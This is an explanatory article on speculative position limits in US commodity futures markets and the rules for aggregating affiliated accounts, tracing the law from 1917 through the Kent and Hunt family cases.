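# Speculative position limits in commodity markets and the rules for counting affiliated accounts as one trader

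## What a position limit is and why it caps holdings rather than trades

A speculative position limit is a ceiling on the number of futures contracts in one commodity that a single trader may hold at one time. Regulators and exchanges use these limits mainly in markets for physical goods such as grain, cotton, cattle, metals and oil. In the United States, Congress first authorized federal limits in the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936, and the regulator is now the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* sets out the current limits, which cover 25 commodity contracts. For example, a speculator in Chicago wheat may hold at most 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels, in the month when a contract falls due. The limit applies regardless of what the trader paid for the contracts or plans to do with them.

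### How futures contracts work

A futures contract is an agreement to deliver a set quantity of a commodity in a named month, at a price the buyer and seller agree on today. The buyer is "long" and the seller is "short". The exchange sets every term except the price. Johnson (1976), in *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Act*, gives the example of a July corn contract in Chicago, which is for 5,000 bushels of No. 2 yellow corn, deliverable there during July.

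Because all July contracts are identical, a trader can cancel one by acquiring its opposite, which is called "offset". Someone who buys at $2.00 a bushel and later sells an identical contract at $2.50 owes nothing further and has gained 50 cents a bushel, just as if he had taken the corn and resold it. The two trades can be with different people because a clearing house becomes the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer. Craig Pirrong put the share of contracts that end in offset at more than 95 percent (Pirrong (1994), in *Squeezes, Corpses, and the Anti-Manipulation Provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act*).

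Each side of a futures contract posts margin rather than paying the full price in advance. Margin is a deposit against losses, typically 2 to 10 percent of the contract's value, and the clearing house transfers gains and losses between the two sides every day. The CFTC's *Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work* gives an example with margin of $650 per wheat contract. With wheat at $3.50 a bushel, that deposit is enough to hold a contract for $17,500 worth of wheat. A trader with $6.5 million could therefore hold 10,000 contracts, or 50 million bushels, although a ten-cent fall in one day would use up $5 million of that deposit. Margin protects the clearing house against default, but it does little to stop a rich trader from building a very large position.

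The same CFTC page shows why people want these contracts. A Kansas farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of wheat sells ten contracts in spring at $3.50 a bushel. By harvest the price has dropped to $3.00. The farmer sells the crop locally at about that price and buys the ten contracts back at $3.00, gaining 50 cents a bushel, or $25,000, which makes up for the lower price of the crop. The farmer doesn't need to haul the wheat to an official delivery point, which would have cost too much.

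The farmer is a hedger, a trader who holds futures to offset a risk in their own business. A speculator has no such risk and holds futures to profit from price changes. Each contract needs a long and a short, so when farmers and grain merchants want to sell more contracts than millers want to buy, speculators have to buy the rest.

A trader can hold both long and short positions in the same commodity. Someone with 300 contracts to buy and 100 to sell is net long 200 contracts, and a position limit applies to that net figure, whether it is long or short.

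Trading in each contract stops at its expiry. Anyone still short must then deliver the goods, and anyone still long must accept and pay for them. Few traders hold contracts until delivery, but the obligation matters to all of them because it ties the futures price to the price of actual grain. If futures were well above the local price at expiry, people would buy grain and deliver it until the gap closed. A trader who wants to get out earlier needs a counterparty, so a short can buy back a contract only if somebody is willing to sell one.

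### Corners and squeezes

The CFTC's glossary defines a corner, in its extreme form, as obtaining contracts that require delivery of more of a commodity than is available. In a squeeze, a lack of supplies forces traders with short positions to buy back their contracts at higher prices. Writers often use the two words interchangeably because a corner tends to produce a squeeze.

In a hypothetical wheat market, the warehouses at the delivery point hold 500,000 bushels, enough to satisfy 100 contracts, and wheat there costs $5.00 a bushel. Over the spring, one trader has bought 160 contracts at $5.00 from several dozen merchants and speculators, none of whom knows how many contracts the trader has accumulated.

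As expiry approaches, the long holder does not sell, so the shorts now owe 800,000 bushels. They can buy up the warehouse wheat and deliver it against 100 of the contracts. For the other 60, they must find wheat farther away, outbid the mills that were going to grind it, and pay the freight, at a total cost of $6.00 a bushel. Their only alternative is to buy back contracts from the long holder, who owns all of them and asks $6.00 a bushel.

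Suppose shorts with ten of the contracts bring in wheat from outside anyway, and the remaining 50 contracts change hands at $6.00. The long holder makes $1.00 a bushel on 250,000 bushels, or $250,000, but must also take 550,000 bushels of wheat at $5.00 in a town that did not need so much. If that wheat sells for $4.80, the long holder loses $110,000 on it and clears $140,000 overall. If it sells for only $4.50, the loss on the wheat is $275,000, and the scheme loses $25,000 overall.

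Traders call this last stage "burying the corpse", and it has ruined people. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, cites a wheat corner in 1898 and BP's corner of the propane market in 2004, in which the high price drew in more deliveries than the cornerer expected. Despite this risk, Pirrong documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921. During two cotton corners in the 1900s, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool back across the Atlantic to deliver it, and the cotton returned to England when the corners ended.

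In the invented market, a trader with 90 contracts who insists on delivery gets warehouse wheat at about $5.00, and nobody is harmed. Each contract beyond 100 forces a short to pay for wheat from elsewhere, and the cost of that wheat sets the most that shorts will pay to get out of their contracts. Freight is usually what makes outside supply more expensive, but other bottlenecks can have the same effect. Pirrong describes how, in 1998, a shortage of capacity to assay silver in London limited how much metal anyone could make deliverable in time, and a corner succeeded even though silver is very cheap to ship.

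A long position should be compared with the deliverable supply that the trader does not already own, which is the comparison *Sheep in Wolves' Clothing* (Pirrong, 2019) uses to define a corner. If the long holder in the example had also bought 400,000 of the 500,000 bushels in store, 21 contracts would have exceeded what was left. A cap on futures does not by itself prevent this, although it is expensive to do because the trader must pay for warehouse wheat in full, while a futures contract needs only margin.

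### Holdings and trades

Two measures of market activity are volume and open interest. Volume is the number of contracts traded in a day. Open interest is the number still outstanding, with each contract counted once although it has two sides (*Volume and Open Interest Columns Explained*, from CME Group, which runs the main Chicago exchanges). Volume is a flow over a period, while open interest is a stock at a given moment. A regulator could cap how many contracts each trader trades or how many each trader holds, and the two caps would restrict different people.

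Suppose a trader buys 500 contracts and sells 500 every day for 40 trading days. This trader trades 40,000 contracts but ends each day holding none, and so cannot demand delivery of any wheat. A second trader who buys four contracts a day and never sells trades only 160 over the same period, 0.4 percent as many, but ends up with the same position that cornered the invented wheat market. A daily trading cap of 100 contracts would stop the first trader but not the second.

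Capping trades would do some harm, because people who trade heavily but hold little are often useful. Scalpers on the old trading floors, for example, stood ready to buy slightly below the last price and sell slightly above it, so everyone else always had someone to trade with.

In 1921 Chester Morrill, an assistant secretary of agriculture, told a Senate committee that the danger lay less in the volume of trading than in the volume of open trades in one person's hands. *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*, by the CFTC's general counsel (Berkovitz, 2009), recounts his testimony. In 1926, after a long study of the grain trade, the Federal Trade Commission called a limit on each trader's open interest "the most important point".

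There was also a reasonable argument for capping trades. J. W. T. Duvel, who headed the federal office that supervised grain futures, complained in 1931 that some individuals did 8, 10 and sometimes 15 percent of a day's business and could sell more in one day than a thousand scattered buyers bought. Such heavy selling can push a price down even if the seller buys everything back within days. The first federal limits therefore capped both the position a trader could hold in a grain and the amount a trader could buy or sell in a day, each at 2 million bushels. The CFTC repealed the daily trading limits in 1979 but kept the position limits.

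After that repeal, the cap on holdings still restrains the one-sided trading that worried Duvel. A trader limited to 2 million bushels long or short can buy or sell at most 4 million bushels, net, before having to trade the other way. The cap does not restrict a trader who buys and sells in equal amounts all day.

### The three parts of a limit

Every limit regime has to settle three matters, and the CFTC has described its own in these terms for many years.

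One part of a position limit is its level, which sets how many contracts a trader may hold, in which commodity and at what time. Levels are usually tightest in the spot month, when delivery falls due and a trader could corner the market. The CFTC sets each federal spot-month limit at or below a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. In the invented market, that would mean at most 25 contracts.

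Position limits also have exemptions, the most important of which is for hedgers. The reason, which the Federal Trade Commission gave in 1926, is that hedges are self-limiting. A Kansas farmer with 50,000 bushels to protect can use ten 5,000-bushel contracts as a hedge, but an eleventh would be speculation.

The last is aggregation, the rule that determines which accounts the regulator adds together before comparing the total with the limit. A cap of 25 contracts stops the wheat corner only if it applies to everything the trader holds. Otherwise, a trader could open seven accounts in the names of relatives and companies, each with its own limit of 25, and hold 175 contracts.

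For this reason the CFTC and the exchanges treat positions as a single trader's when they are under common ownership or control, or when their holders trade under an express or implied agreement. The limit is public, but deciding whether two accounts belong together depends on facts about people and companies that often have good reasons to keep their affairs separate.

### The case for limits and the standing objection

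American law limits positions on the claim that a large enough position can disturb a market at any time, whatever its holder intends. The risk of corners alone would justify only a cap on long positions around delivery. The Federal Trade Commission wrote in 1926 that, whether or not a trader wished to manipulate the market, "if he is large enough he can cause disturbances in the market". Herbert Hoover, who had run the government's food administration during the First World War, argued in 1921 that many small speculators make different guesses and largely cancel one another out, but nothing offsets a position that outweighs the rest.

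After the silver price collapsed in 1980, the CFTC also argued that a trader's net position affects the price for as long as the trader holds it, and that a huge position worsens a price swing if the holder has to sell quickly. Margin requirements can force such sales without anyone planning it. When the price falls, holders must put up more cash, and those who cannot must sell, which lowers the price further.

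A cap that ignores intent is also far easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. To prove manipulation, Pirrong explained in 1994, a prosecutor had to show that the price was artificial, that the accused had the power to make it so and that the accused intended it. In 1982 the CFTC's commissioners found the evidence unpersuasive in a case where the price of corn rose 30 percent on the last day of trading in the July 1973 contract, and physical corn sold immediately afterwards for 30 percent less than the closing futures price. To enforce a position limit, the regulator has to count contracts and identify their owner.

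When limits were first proposed, critics objected that they would hurt hedgers. The president of the Kansas City Board of Trade told Congress in 1921 that legislation would reduce speculation so much "as to make hedging a most difficult thing". Limits can have this effect. Suppose hedgers want to sell 5,000 contracts more than other hedgers want to buy, and the limit is 500 per speculator. If only six large funds are willing to hold that much risk, they can buy 3,000 between them. The other 2,000 must go to smaller or more cautious traders, who will want a lower price, so the farmers who are hedging receive less. Pirrong adds that large speculators are often well informed, so limiting how much they buy and sell also keeps some of their information out of the price.

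How much harm this does depends on how often the limit binds and whether other speculators are ready to take up the remainder. Pirrong thought the harm great enough to justify abolishing limits and relying on heavy penalties after the fact, since corners leave clear traces in prices and shipments and only the wealthy can attempt them. But he also said that the courts and the CFTC had made such penalties almost impossible to impose, so the law of manipulation would have to change before penalties could replace limits.

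Pirrong's narrower complaint is harder to answer. A rule aimed only at corners would apply only to long positions in the delivery month, but the limits of 1994 also covered short positions and earlier months. Federal limits now reach beyond the spot month in only nine of the 25 contracts, but they still apply to both longs and shorts. He thinks even a limit on only long positions in the delivery month would often be set at the wrong level, because a market's exposure to a corner changes with inventories and freight, and the regulator knows less about either than traders do.

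## The first federal limits and the first split accounts, 1917 to 1969

The first American cap on futures trading was a voluntary wartime limit of 500,000 bushels in corn, which the US Food Administration secured. Wheat futures stopped trading under the Food Control Act of 1917. Herbert Hoover told Congress in 1921 that the corn limit had worked, with no manipulation and little interference with hedging. But Hoover was judging his own program, and results from a period with no wheat futures trading are hard to generalize.

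Congress did not make the cap permanent. In May 1921 the House passed a bill that would have required exchanges to limit speculation, but the Senate rejected that requirement. Berkovitz recounts that the Grain Futures Act of 1922 contained no limits either. Under that act, a new agency, the Grain Futures Administration, began collecting daily reports from large traders in July 1923. Within three years it was using the reports to argue for a cap.

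### The wheat traders of 1925

Wheat in Chicago rose from about $1.10 a bushel in June 1924 to $2.00 at the end of January 1925, then fell more than 50 cents in March. Millers, grain merchants and consumer groups were unhappy, and the Senate called for an investigation. Hoffman, who had worked with the Grain Futures Administration since 1924, summarized the investigators' findings in *Grain Prices and the Futures Market* (1941).

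Thousands of people were probably speculating in wheat that winter, but only 302 had positions that reached 100,000 bushels, and together they held about a third of all long contracts. Eight of them had positions of 2 million bushels or more at some point. Five of those eight also bought or sold at least 2 million bushels, net, in a single day. Such trades occurred on 15 days between January and April, and on 12 of those days the price moved in the same direction as the trading. One trader sold 3 million bushels on March 13, and wheat fell more than 14 cents. But when another trader bought 2 million bushels on February 6, the price fell 6 cents.

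Hoffman also combined the large speculators' trades for the whole of 1925 and 1926:

| Net amount large speculators bought or sold in a day | Number of days | Share of days when the price moved the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 bushels or more | 374 | 69% |
| 1 million or more | 251 | 75% |
| 2 million or more | 125 | 82% |
| 3 million or more | 64 | 86% |
| 5 million or more | 23 | 91% |

Hoffman thought the big traders' orders had moved the price. A broker with an order to buy 500,000 bushels had to shout a series of bids for perhaps 25,000 to 100,000 bushels each, and unless enough sellers answered at once, the price rose. Other traders noticed, guessed who was buying and sometimes joined in. Hoffman doubted that the big traders were simply good forecasters, because they would have had to foresee price changes seconds ahead but not a day ahead, and four of the five misjudged the market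 over those months.

The daily figures could also reflect traders reacting to price changes. A trader who sees wheat rising in the morning and buys 2 million bushels at noon produces the same match between trading and price, and Hoffman noted that many professionals in the trading pit did buy when prices rose. The match in the table gets steadily closer as trades get larger, with no jump at 2 million bushels, so the figure that became the federal limit looks more like a convenient cutoff than a point at which trading turned harmful.

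In June 1926 the agency reported to the Senate that heavy trading by a few professional speculators had caused most of the "wide and erratic price fluctuations", but that its investigators had found no concerted attempt to manipulate the market. A follow-up study of five large traders over the rest of 1926 also found no sign that they acted together, and on some days they traded against one another.

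This absence of a conspiracy was an argument for a cap, because a ban on manipulation would not stop traders who acted separately and upset the price without meaning to. The Federal Trade Commission took the same view of intent that year. It also recommended that traders report large trades and that exchanges publish open interest daily.

### The exchanges' objections and Cutten's 32 accounts

The exchanges still opposed limits ten years later. In April 1936 the Chicago Board of Trade told a Senate committee that it could not accept limits on speculation "under any circumstances in principle". A senator asked why the Board would give one of its own committees almost unlimited power but refuse defined powers to the Secretary of Agriculture. The Board's witness, C. D. Sturtevant, replied, "We think we can do a better job." The Board's vice president, Siebel Harris, was more conciliatory. He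 said he did not object to what the existing agency would do, but that traders feared what any commission might do, and their uncertainty would hurt the market.

By then the exchanges' claim to do a better job was hard to believe, partly because of Arthur Cutten, perhaps the most notorious grain speculator of the period. Traders had to report positions above 500,000 bushels to the government. Cutten opened 32 accounts at seven firms in the names of friends and relatives and kept each at 495,000 bushels or less. Together, the accounts could have held almost 16 million bushels without a report. He was once short about 7 million bushels. In 1932 he wrote that the scrutiny of government clerks was "galling beyond my powers of expression".

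Cutten had no position limit to evade, but the same trick would defeat one. The government's case against him failed in the Supreme Court in 1936. J. W. T. Duvel explained in a foreword to Hoffman's study that, under the old law, officials could pursue some major offenses only while the trader was still committing them. Congress fixed this later that year in the Commodity Exchange Act, which also authorized position limits.

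### Section 4a and the order of December 1938

Section 4a of the act begins by declaring that excessive speculation burdens interstate commerce when it causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations or unwarranted changes" in a commodity's price. This wording was meant to base the act on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. In 1922 the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier grain law based on the power to tax, and Chief Justice Taft had suggested that a law based on the commerce power might survive.

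Congress then directed the Commodity Exchange Commission to set, after notice and a hearing, whatever limits it found necessary to "diminish, eliminate, or prevent" that burden. The commission consisted of the secretaries of agriculture and commerce and the attorney general. Because it could act to prevent a burden, it did not have to show that speculation had already disrupted a market before setting a limit there.

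The act exempted bona fide hedging but defined it narrowly. Futures sales counted as hedges only up to the amount of the commodity the trader owned or had bought, and futures purchases only up to the amount the trader had sold. Farmers could also hedge crops they expected to raise within the next twelve months. Congress rejected an amendment to let manufacturers hedge expected sales of grain products, but later rules widened the exemption.

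The commission opened hearings in Chicago in December 1937 and issued its first order on December 22, 1938. The text survives in the CFTC's copy of *In re Corn Products Refining Company* (1954), which quoted it at length. The order covered wheat, corn, oats, barley, rye, flaxseed and grain sorghums. The commission found that trading by anyone with a speculative position above 2 million bushels tended to cause unwarranted price changes, and that the market did not need such trading for liquidity or hedging.

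The commission therefore set a position limit of 2 million bushels, or 400 contracts of 5,000 bushels. The limit applied to the net position that one person could "hold or control" on one exchange, in any one delivery month or in all months combined. A trader could hold up to 3 million bushels in all months combined if the extra contracts offset a position in the same grain on another exchange. The commission also set a daily trading limit of 2 million bushels, which applied separately to purchases and sales.

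Under the daily limit, a dealer who had bought 2 million bushels in the morning had to stop buying even if he had already resold all of it, which left one fewer buyer for anyone selling that afternoon. The University of Illinois site farmdoc daily (2012) says daily trading limits were abolished because they reduced liquidity in active periods, when it was most needed. The CFTC repealed the last of them in 1979.

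The 1936 act referred to limits on "the amount of trading", which left some doubt about whether the government could enforce limits on positions. This doubt became a practical problem in 1963 with the "salad oil" scandal, in which Anthony DeAngelis tried to corner the soybean market while borrowing against tanks filled mostly with water. In 1968, Congress clarified that the regulator could enforce limits on positions as well as on daily trading.

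### A company and its own subsidiary

A dispute over hedging by the Corn Products Refining Company of New York raised an early question about affiliates. The company ground more than 50 million bushels of corn a year, and in April 1952 it was long 3.65 million bushels of corn futures. It argued that all of these were hedges. The sales it cited included fixed-price contracts to supply dextrose, a corn sugar, to its wholly owned sales company. Making that dextrose would take about 2 million bushels of corn.

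Thomas Flavin, the Department of Agriculture's judicial officer, decided in 1954 that these contracts carried no risk for the company to hedge. If corn went up by 10 cents a bushel, the parent would pay about $200,000 more for its corn and could not charge the subsidiary more for the dextrose. But the subsidiary would have bought dextrose below the new market price, and its gain would belong to the parent. Flavin acknowledged that he might be disregarding the legal separation between the two companies, but he reasoned that otherwise any large firm could escape the limit by signing contracts with its own subsidiaries.

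After Flavin allowed for the genuine hedges, the company was about 314,500 bushels over the limit. If the subsidiary's contracts had counted, it would have been well under. Flavin thought people could honestly disagree about the law, so he suspended the company from trading for only one day.

### Persons acting together

By the 1960s the commission's orders also applied the limits on positions and daily trading to people "acting pursuant to an expressed or implied agreement or understanding" as though they were one individual. An expressed agreement is one the traders put into words, and an implied agreement is one a regulator or judge infers from how they behave.

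### The Kent family's wheat, soybeans and potatoes

In 1969, Flavin applied that clause to a family from Greenville, Mississippi. The facts come from his decision, *In re J. H. Kent, The Kent Company, and Edward C. Epperson*, in the CFTC's case file. J. H. Kent had about 30 years' experience in futures and managed trading for The Kent Company, a family partnership with accounts under three names. His son-in-law, Edward Epperson, had worked for the partnership since 1950 and never earned more than $14,000 a year there. In January 1965 one of the partnership's accounts exceeded the soybean limit, and an official wrote to Kent about it and enclosed a list of all the limits.

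On December 15, 1965, the partnership's wheat position reached 2 million bushels, the most it could hold. Five days later Epperson bought 2 million bushels of wheat. He had never traded a regulated commodity, and his only earlier futures purchase was 50 contracts of pork bellies, which the act did not yet cover. His wheat position and the partnership's then stayed unchanged for about ten weeks.

The soybean trades were spreads, in which a trader sells one delivery month and buys another to profit from a change in the difference between their prices. On January 11, 1966, the partnership reached 2 million bushels short in August soybeans and 2 million long in September. Epperson set up the same position that day and the next. Each spread netted to zero, but the limit also applied to each month separately, and the family was short a combined 4 million bushels in August alone.

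In July and August 1966, four accounts began trading Maine potato futures on the New York Mercantile Exchange. They belonged to the partnership, Epperson, another son-in-law named Robert Wood, and Kent's daughter-in-law Rebecca. By August 2 each account held 150 carlots (railroad carloads) of May potatoes, the limit for that contract. On August 12 each bought 100 carlots for April. Each account was within the overall potato limit of 350 carlots, but together they held as many as 1,073.

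Kent and Epperson did not dispute any of these trades. In their defense, Epperson said he studied the market, asked his father-in-law's advice and borrowed money from the partnership, but traded on his own judgment. Their lawyer added that there was no direct proof of an agreement, and that the accounts had often bought and sold on different days.

The most revealing evidence was how their broker, Goodbody & Company, filled the soybean orders. Brokers normally fill orders in the sequence they receive them. Goodbody had three orders, totaling 3.9 million bushels, for the same spread at the same price difference, and on January 11 it traded 2.85 million of those bushels.

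| Order | Size (bushels) | Amount due in normal sequence | Amount filled on January 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership, January 5 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Epperson, January 11, 10:28 a.m. | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Partnership, January 11, 12:02 p.m. | 1,500,000 | 450,000 | 1,500,000 |

Epperson's order had arrived an hour and a half before the partnership's second order but got only what was left over. Flavin concluded that someone had told the broker which account to fill first, and that this made sense only if one person was directing both accounts. The defense blamed poor communication between brokers but offered no evidence of it.

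Flavin inferred the agreement from several other signs:

- Epperson started trading at the maximum size when the partnership had run out of room, yet under cross-examination he showed little knowledge of futures.
- Kent had advanced him more than $1.23 million of the partnership's money without security, about 88 times his top salary. Epperson first testified to loans of $780,000, then checked his records and remembered another $551,000. He said he had repaid over $990,000 but could not find the canceled checks.
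- The two soybean positions were identical in size, months and price difference, and the later orders to close them also specified the same difference.
- In February 1966 a Goodbody office sent a message that Epperson's account wished to sell pork bellies after one of the partnership's accounts had closed its own position.
- The four potato accounts entered the market within a week of one another and built nearly the same positions. In October the three relatives' accounts sold most of their May potatoes, usually in matching quantities on the same days, while the partnership's account did not trade.
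- Kent had told a government investigator in January 1966 that Epperson followed the pattern of trading he set for the partnership. Kent also asked whether an employee could copy an employer's trades without combining the accounts in reports.

Werner Lehnberg, a partner at Goodbody, testified for the family that he saw no pattern. But in February 1966 he had told investigators that Epperson's account may have been set up to take contracts that would have put Kent's account over the limit.

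Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Goodbody sold out the partnership's soybean position before Epperson's, but the partnership's order had arrived three days earlier and so was entitled to go first. Flavin counted both simultaneous potato purchases and staggered wheat purchases as parts of a plan, so timing alone could hardly have cleared the family. Relatives who merely took Kent's advice might also have made similar trades, a difficulty that returned with the Hunt family's soybeans in the 1970s. The money and the broker's treatment of the January orders are much harder to explain by advice alone.

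Flavin relied on antitrust cases in which courts had inferred an agreement from a course of conduct, without any formal contract. He did not believe that the advances were real loans, but he said the issue was whether the accounts traded under an agreement or unified control. Epperson's claim that he would keep the profits was therefore no defense. Flavin also rejected the family's defense that brokers had told them the trades were legal, because he held that anyone who intentionally does a prohibited act acts willfully, even on bad advice.

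On June 6, 1969, almost three years after the potato trades, he barred Kent, the partnership and Epperson from all the regulated futures exchanges for 90 days, starting 30 days after the decision. Rebecca Kent and Robert Wood, whose accounts had held about half of the potatoes, were not defendants, but the ban covered any trading by the three barred parties through people they controlled.

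## The Hunt family's soybeans, 1976 to 1979

The Kent decision rested largely on the fact that an employee could not have paid for his own trades. The Hunts of Dallas were harder to judge, because several of them could afford large positions and had their own reasons to buy. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt were sons of the oil billionaire H. L. Hunt and the chief officers of the Hunt Energy Corporation. On April 28, 1977, the CFTC sued the two brothers, five of their children and a family company, Hunt Holdings, for jointly exceeding the limit of 3 million bushels in soybean futures.

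In September of that year, Judge Frank McGarr of the federal district court in Chicago found that the Hunts had broken the limit, but he refused to order any remedy. Both sides appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al* (1979), the court upheld the finding of a violation and reversed his decision on remedies.

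### How the family's position grew

The brothers entered the soybean market in mid-1976. By August 1 each was consistently long 3 million bushels, usually in the nearest delivery month. By January 1977 each held 3 million bushels for March delivery, bought at almost the same times and in almost the same amounts. Over the next six weeks they each made eight trades on the same days, through the same broker and at nearly the same prices. Charles Mercer, an employee of Hunt Energy, prepared statements showing the brothers' combined holdings and unrealized profits and losses.

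On February 25, when both brothers were at the limit, Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels of May soybeans in the name of his son Houston. On March 3 he ordered another 750,000 for accounts he had opened for his three daughters, in equal shares. The four children had no part in opening the accounts, placing these orders or finding the money. Their bank accounts did not hold enough to cover the purchases, so their father made short-term, interest-free transfers from his own. The composite report he received then included their trades.

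On March 1 Herbert Hunt and his wife transferred their interests in a company, Hunt Holdings, to their three sons. Less than a week later one son, Douglas, began buying July soybeans personally and through Hunt Holdings, whose trading he controlled. Herbert advanced him some of the money and also made temporary advances to Bunker.

The brothers added to these positions with spreads. They bought "old crop" contracts, for soybeans already harvested, and sold "new crop" contracts, for the coming harvest. The new-crop sales let them buy more under the limit for all months combined, but not under the limit for each single month. The same was true of the Kents' spreads.

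By April 14, 1977, the family held more than 23 million bushels of old-crop soybeans: over 10.8 million for May, 7.7 million for July and 5.2 million for August. The May position alone was more than three times the limit for one trader. That day the CFTC told the family in a letter that it could count their trading together, and two weeks later it sued.

The CFTC's lawsuit did not charge the Hunts with manipulation, and the agency conceded in court that the family's trading had not affected the market. Time, however, reported that the agency had accused the Hunts of trying, in effect, to corner a dwindling supply of soybeans.

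### Agreement without intent

The CFTC could combine the Hunts' positions if one of them controlled the others' trading, or if they traded under an express or implied agreement. Its enforcement staff focused mainly on whether there was such an agreement.

Judge McGarr did not think that similar trades were enough to prove an agreement. He wrote that friends who discuss the market, or clients of the same adviser, may buy and sell at the same time because they have come to believe the same things. The CFTC quoted this passage in 2004 when it dismissed a case against another family, *In the Matter of Gary K. Bielfeldt*. Judge McGarr was persuaded that the Hunts had an agreement because some family members had not used their own judgment in some trades and the family kept centralized reports.

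The evidence is strongest for Bunker Hunt and his children, because he placed their first orders and supplied the money. If he was still at his own limit on March 3, those orders brought his side of the family to 4.5 million bushels, so he would have been over the limit even without counting his brother's soybeans. The connection between the brothers is easier to dispute. Two men who worked together and agreed about soybeans might well have bought on the same days without coordinating, so the shared reports and the advances are stronger evidence than the timing of their purchases.

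The Hunts argued that the CFTC also had to prove they intended to move prices or exceed the limit. The Seventh Circuit found no such requirement in the statute or its legislative history. In a 1968 report on amendments to the act, a Senate committee had written that an excessive position could be a violation "regardless of how or when or for what purpose such position was created." The court therefore held that exceeding the limit is itself a violation, whether by one person or by several acting in concert.

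Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent. It fits the original argument for limits, that a large position can disturb a market whatever its holder intends. Later courts have followed the decision. In the Ninth Circuit's *Saberi v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2007), a trader was short 50 pork belly contracts at one broker and 43 at another when the limit on his combined position fell to 50. The judges considered his intent irrelevant to civil liability, although the criminal provision does require intent. Zwirb, in *Hong Kong Hedge Fund Settles Charges for Exceeding Spot Month Position Limit*, still describes a breach as "essentially a strict liability offense".

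Howard Markey, a visiting judge on the three-judge panel, agreed that the finding of a violation should stand but objected to this reasoning. He wrote that people can't act in concert without knowing it, so an "agreement or understanding" requires some intent. Otherwise a regulator could add up any two traders' positions afterwards and declare a violation.

Judge Markey was right to distinguish two mental states. A trader can be liable without knowing that the group's total is above the limit, but the CFTC must first show that there is a group. The majority looked for evidence of an agreement, but its broad statement that intent was unnecessary left unclear how much each member had to know. For instance, Houston Hunt had no part in the first order placed in his name, yet the court held that all the children were complicit.

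### The Hunts' defense

The family's broadest argument was that the limit itself was invalid because nobody had shown that large traders' positions caused price swings. The limit had been 1 million bushels in 1951 and 2 million from 1953. The CFTC's predecessor, the Commodity Exchange Authority, raised it to 3 million in 1971. The Hunts said the Authority had never compared changes in large traders' positions with changes in soybean prices. They cited studies from 1971 and 1973, the expert witness T. A. Hieronymus, and a CFTC commissioner who had questioned the limit.

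The court refused to weigh most of this evidence because it was not in the record the Authority had used in 1971. A judge reviewing a regulation asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error, not whether a different limit would have been better. The court reasoned that if traders could defend themselves with new studies, every enforcement case could reopen the debate over the rule.

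One document the Hunts relied on, the Callander Report, was in the record. The Authority's staff had prepared it to help the agency decide whether to raise the limit, and parts of it played down the dangers of large positions. The court said that this was natural in a report that recommended a higher limit, and that other parts described the harm large traders could do. The court also found that the Authority had properly published its proposal, invited comments and held a hearing.

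This was enough for the court to uphold the regulation, but the court decided only that reasonable people could disagree and that Congress had left the choice to the agency. It did not find that 3 million bushels was the right limit, or that holding more would move prices.

The Hunts also said that family members made their own decisions. Some of the children sold when their fathers bought, and some accounts never came near the limit. The majority deferred to Judge McGarr, who had heard the witnesses, and thought that the matching trades, the money and the reports supported his conclusion. Judge Markey found the evidence of an agreement "feeble" but accepted that it was not weak enough for an appeals court to overturn the finding.

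Unlike Arthur Cutten, who divided his grain among 32 accounts to avoid reporting, the Hunt family had reported all its trades to the CFTC on time. Those reports led to the lawsuit, and under strict liability, having reported the trades could not excuse the violation.

Judge Markey also pointed out that the family's net long position was less than 2 percent of all soybean contracts. That figure makes the word "corner" look doubtful, but it is a poor measure of the danger of a squeeze because the family's long position was concentrated in old-crop months.

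### The CFTC publishes the positions

On the day it sued, the CFTC made the Hunts' soybean positions public. It normally keeps traders' positions confidential, but the Commodity Exchange Act allowed it to name traders and publish the facts of any market operation that, in its judgment, disrupted or tended to disrupt a market or otherwise harmed producers and consumers.

Publication can cost a trader with a large position money. Once other traders know that a family may have to sell millions of bushels, they can sell first or wait to buy until the price drops. The Hunts asked for damages and for an order against further disclosure. On May 19 Judge McGarr barred the CFTC from publishing more about their trading without his approval, but he lifted the order on September 22.

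The order was no longer in force, so the appeals court did not decide whether he had been entitled to issue it. The court rejected the claim for damages because Congress had not allowed such suits against the CFTC, and because Commissioner Bagley and the agency's staff had acted within their official duties.

The CFTC conceded that the Hunts' trading had no effect on the market, which makes its decision to publish harder to defend. The statute still gave it discretion to judge that the trading might disrupt the market later or was harmful in some other way. But publication put pressure on the family five months before any court had found a violation. Judge Markey thought publication had "virtually required" them to keep their contracts until they expired.

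### The injunction and the pooled reports

To get an injunction against future violations, the CFTC had to show a reasonable likelihood that the Hunts would exceed the limit again. Judge McGarr saw no evidence of this. He called the case the "first clear cut application" of the limit to a family's trading and thought declaring the trades unlawful was enough.

The majority ordered an injunction anyway. It called the violation systematic and noted that the Hunts had kept the positions until the contracts ended, would probably trade soybeans again, and insisted they had done nothing wrong. It included the younger Hunts because they were also rich enough to build large positions.

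Judge Markey objected that the same appeals court had upheld an earlier refusal of an injunction in May 1977, and that the family had since reduced its combined position to within the limit. He also thought it unfair to count the Hunts' belief in their innocence against them in such a new kind of case. The Hunts' decision to keep their positions is weaker evidence than the majority suggested, since Judge McGarr had lifted a restraining order so that they could carry out the contracts.

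His most important objection was that the family would need centralized reports to obey the combined limit, and such reports were one of the two grounds on which Judge McGarr had found that they were acting together. The CFTC wanted to hold all eight defendants to a total of 3 million bushels, so none of them could know how much room was left without knowing what the other seven held.

Suppose eight relatives share a limit of 3 million bushels. They could each stay below 375,000 bushels, but they would first have to agree to divide the limit that way. If they want more flexibility, somebody has to add up the positions each day and tell a daughter who wants another 200,000 bushels whether she may buy them. Once the family decides who may use the rest of the limit, its members are no longer trading independently.

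This was less of a problem for the Hunts than Judge Markey implied. The court had already decided that they were one trader, so pooling their reports could not make that finding worse, though it could hurt them if they later tried to prove that they had stopped trading together.

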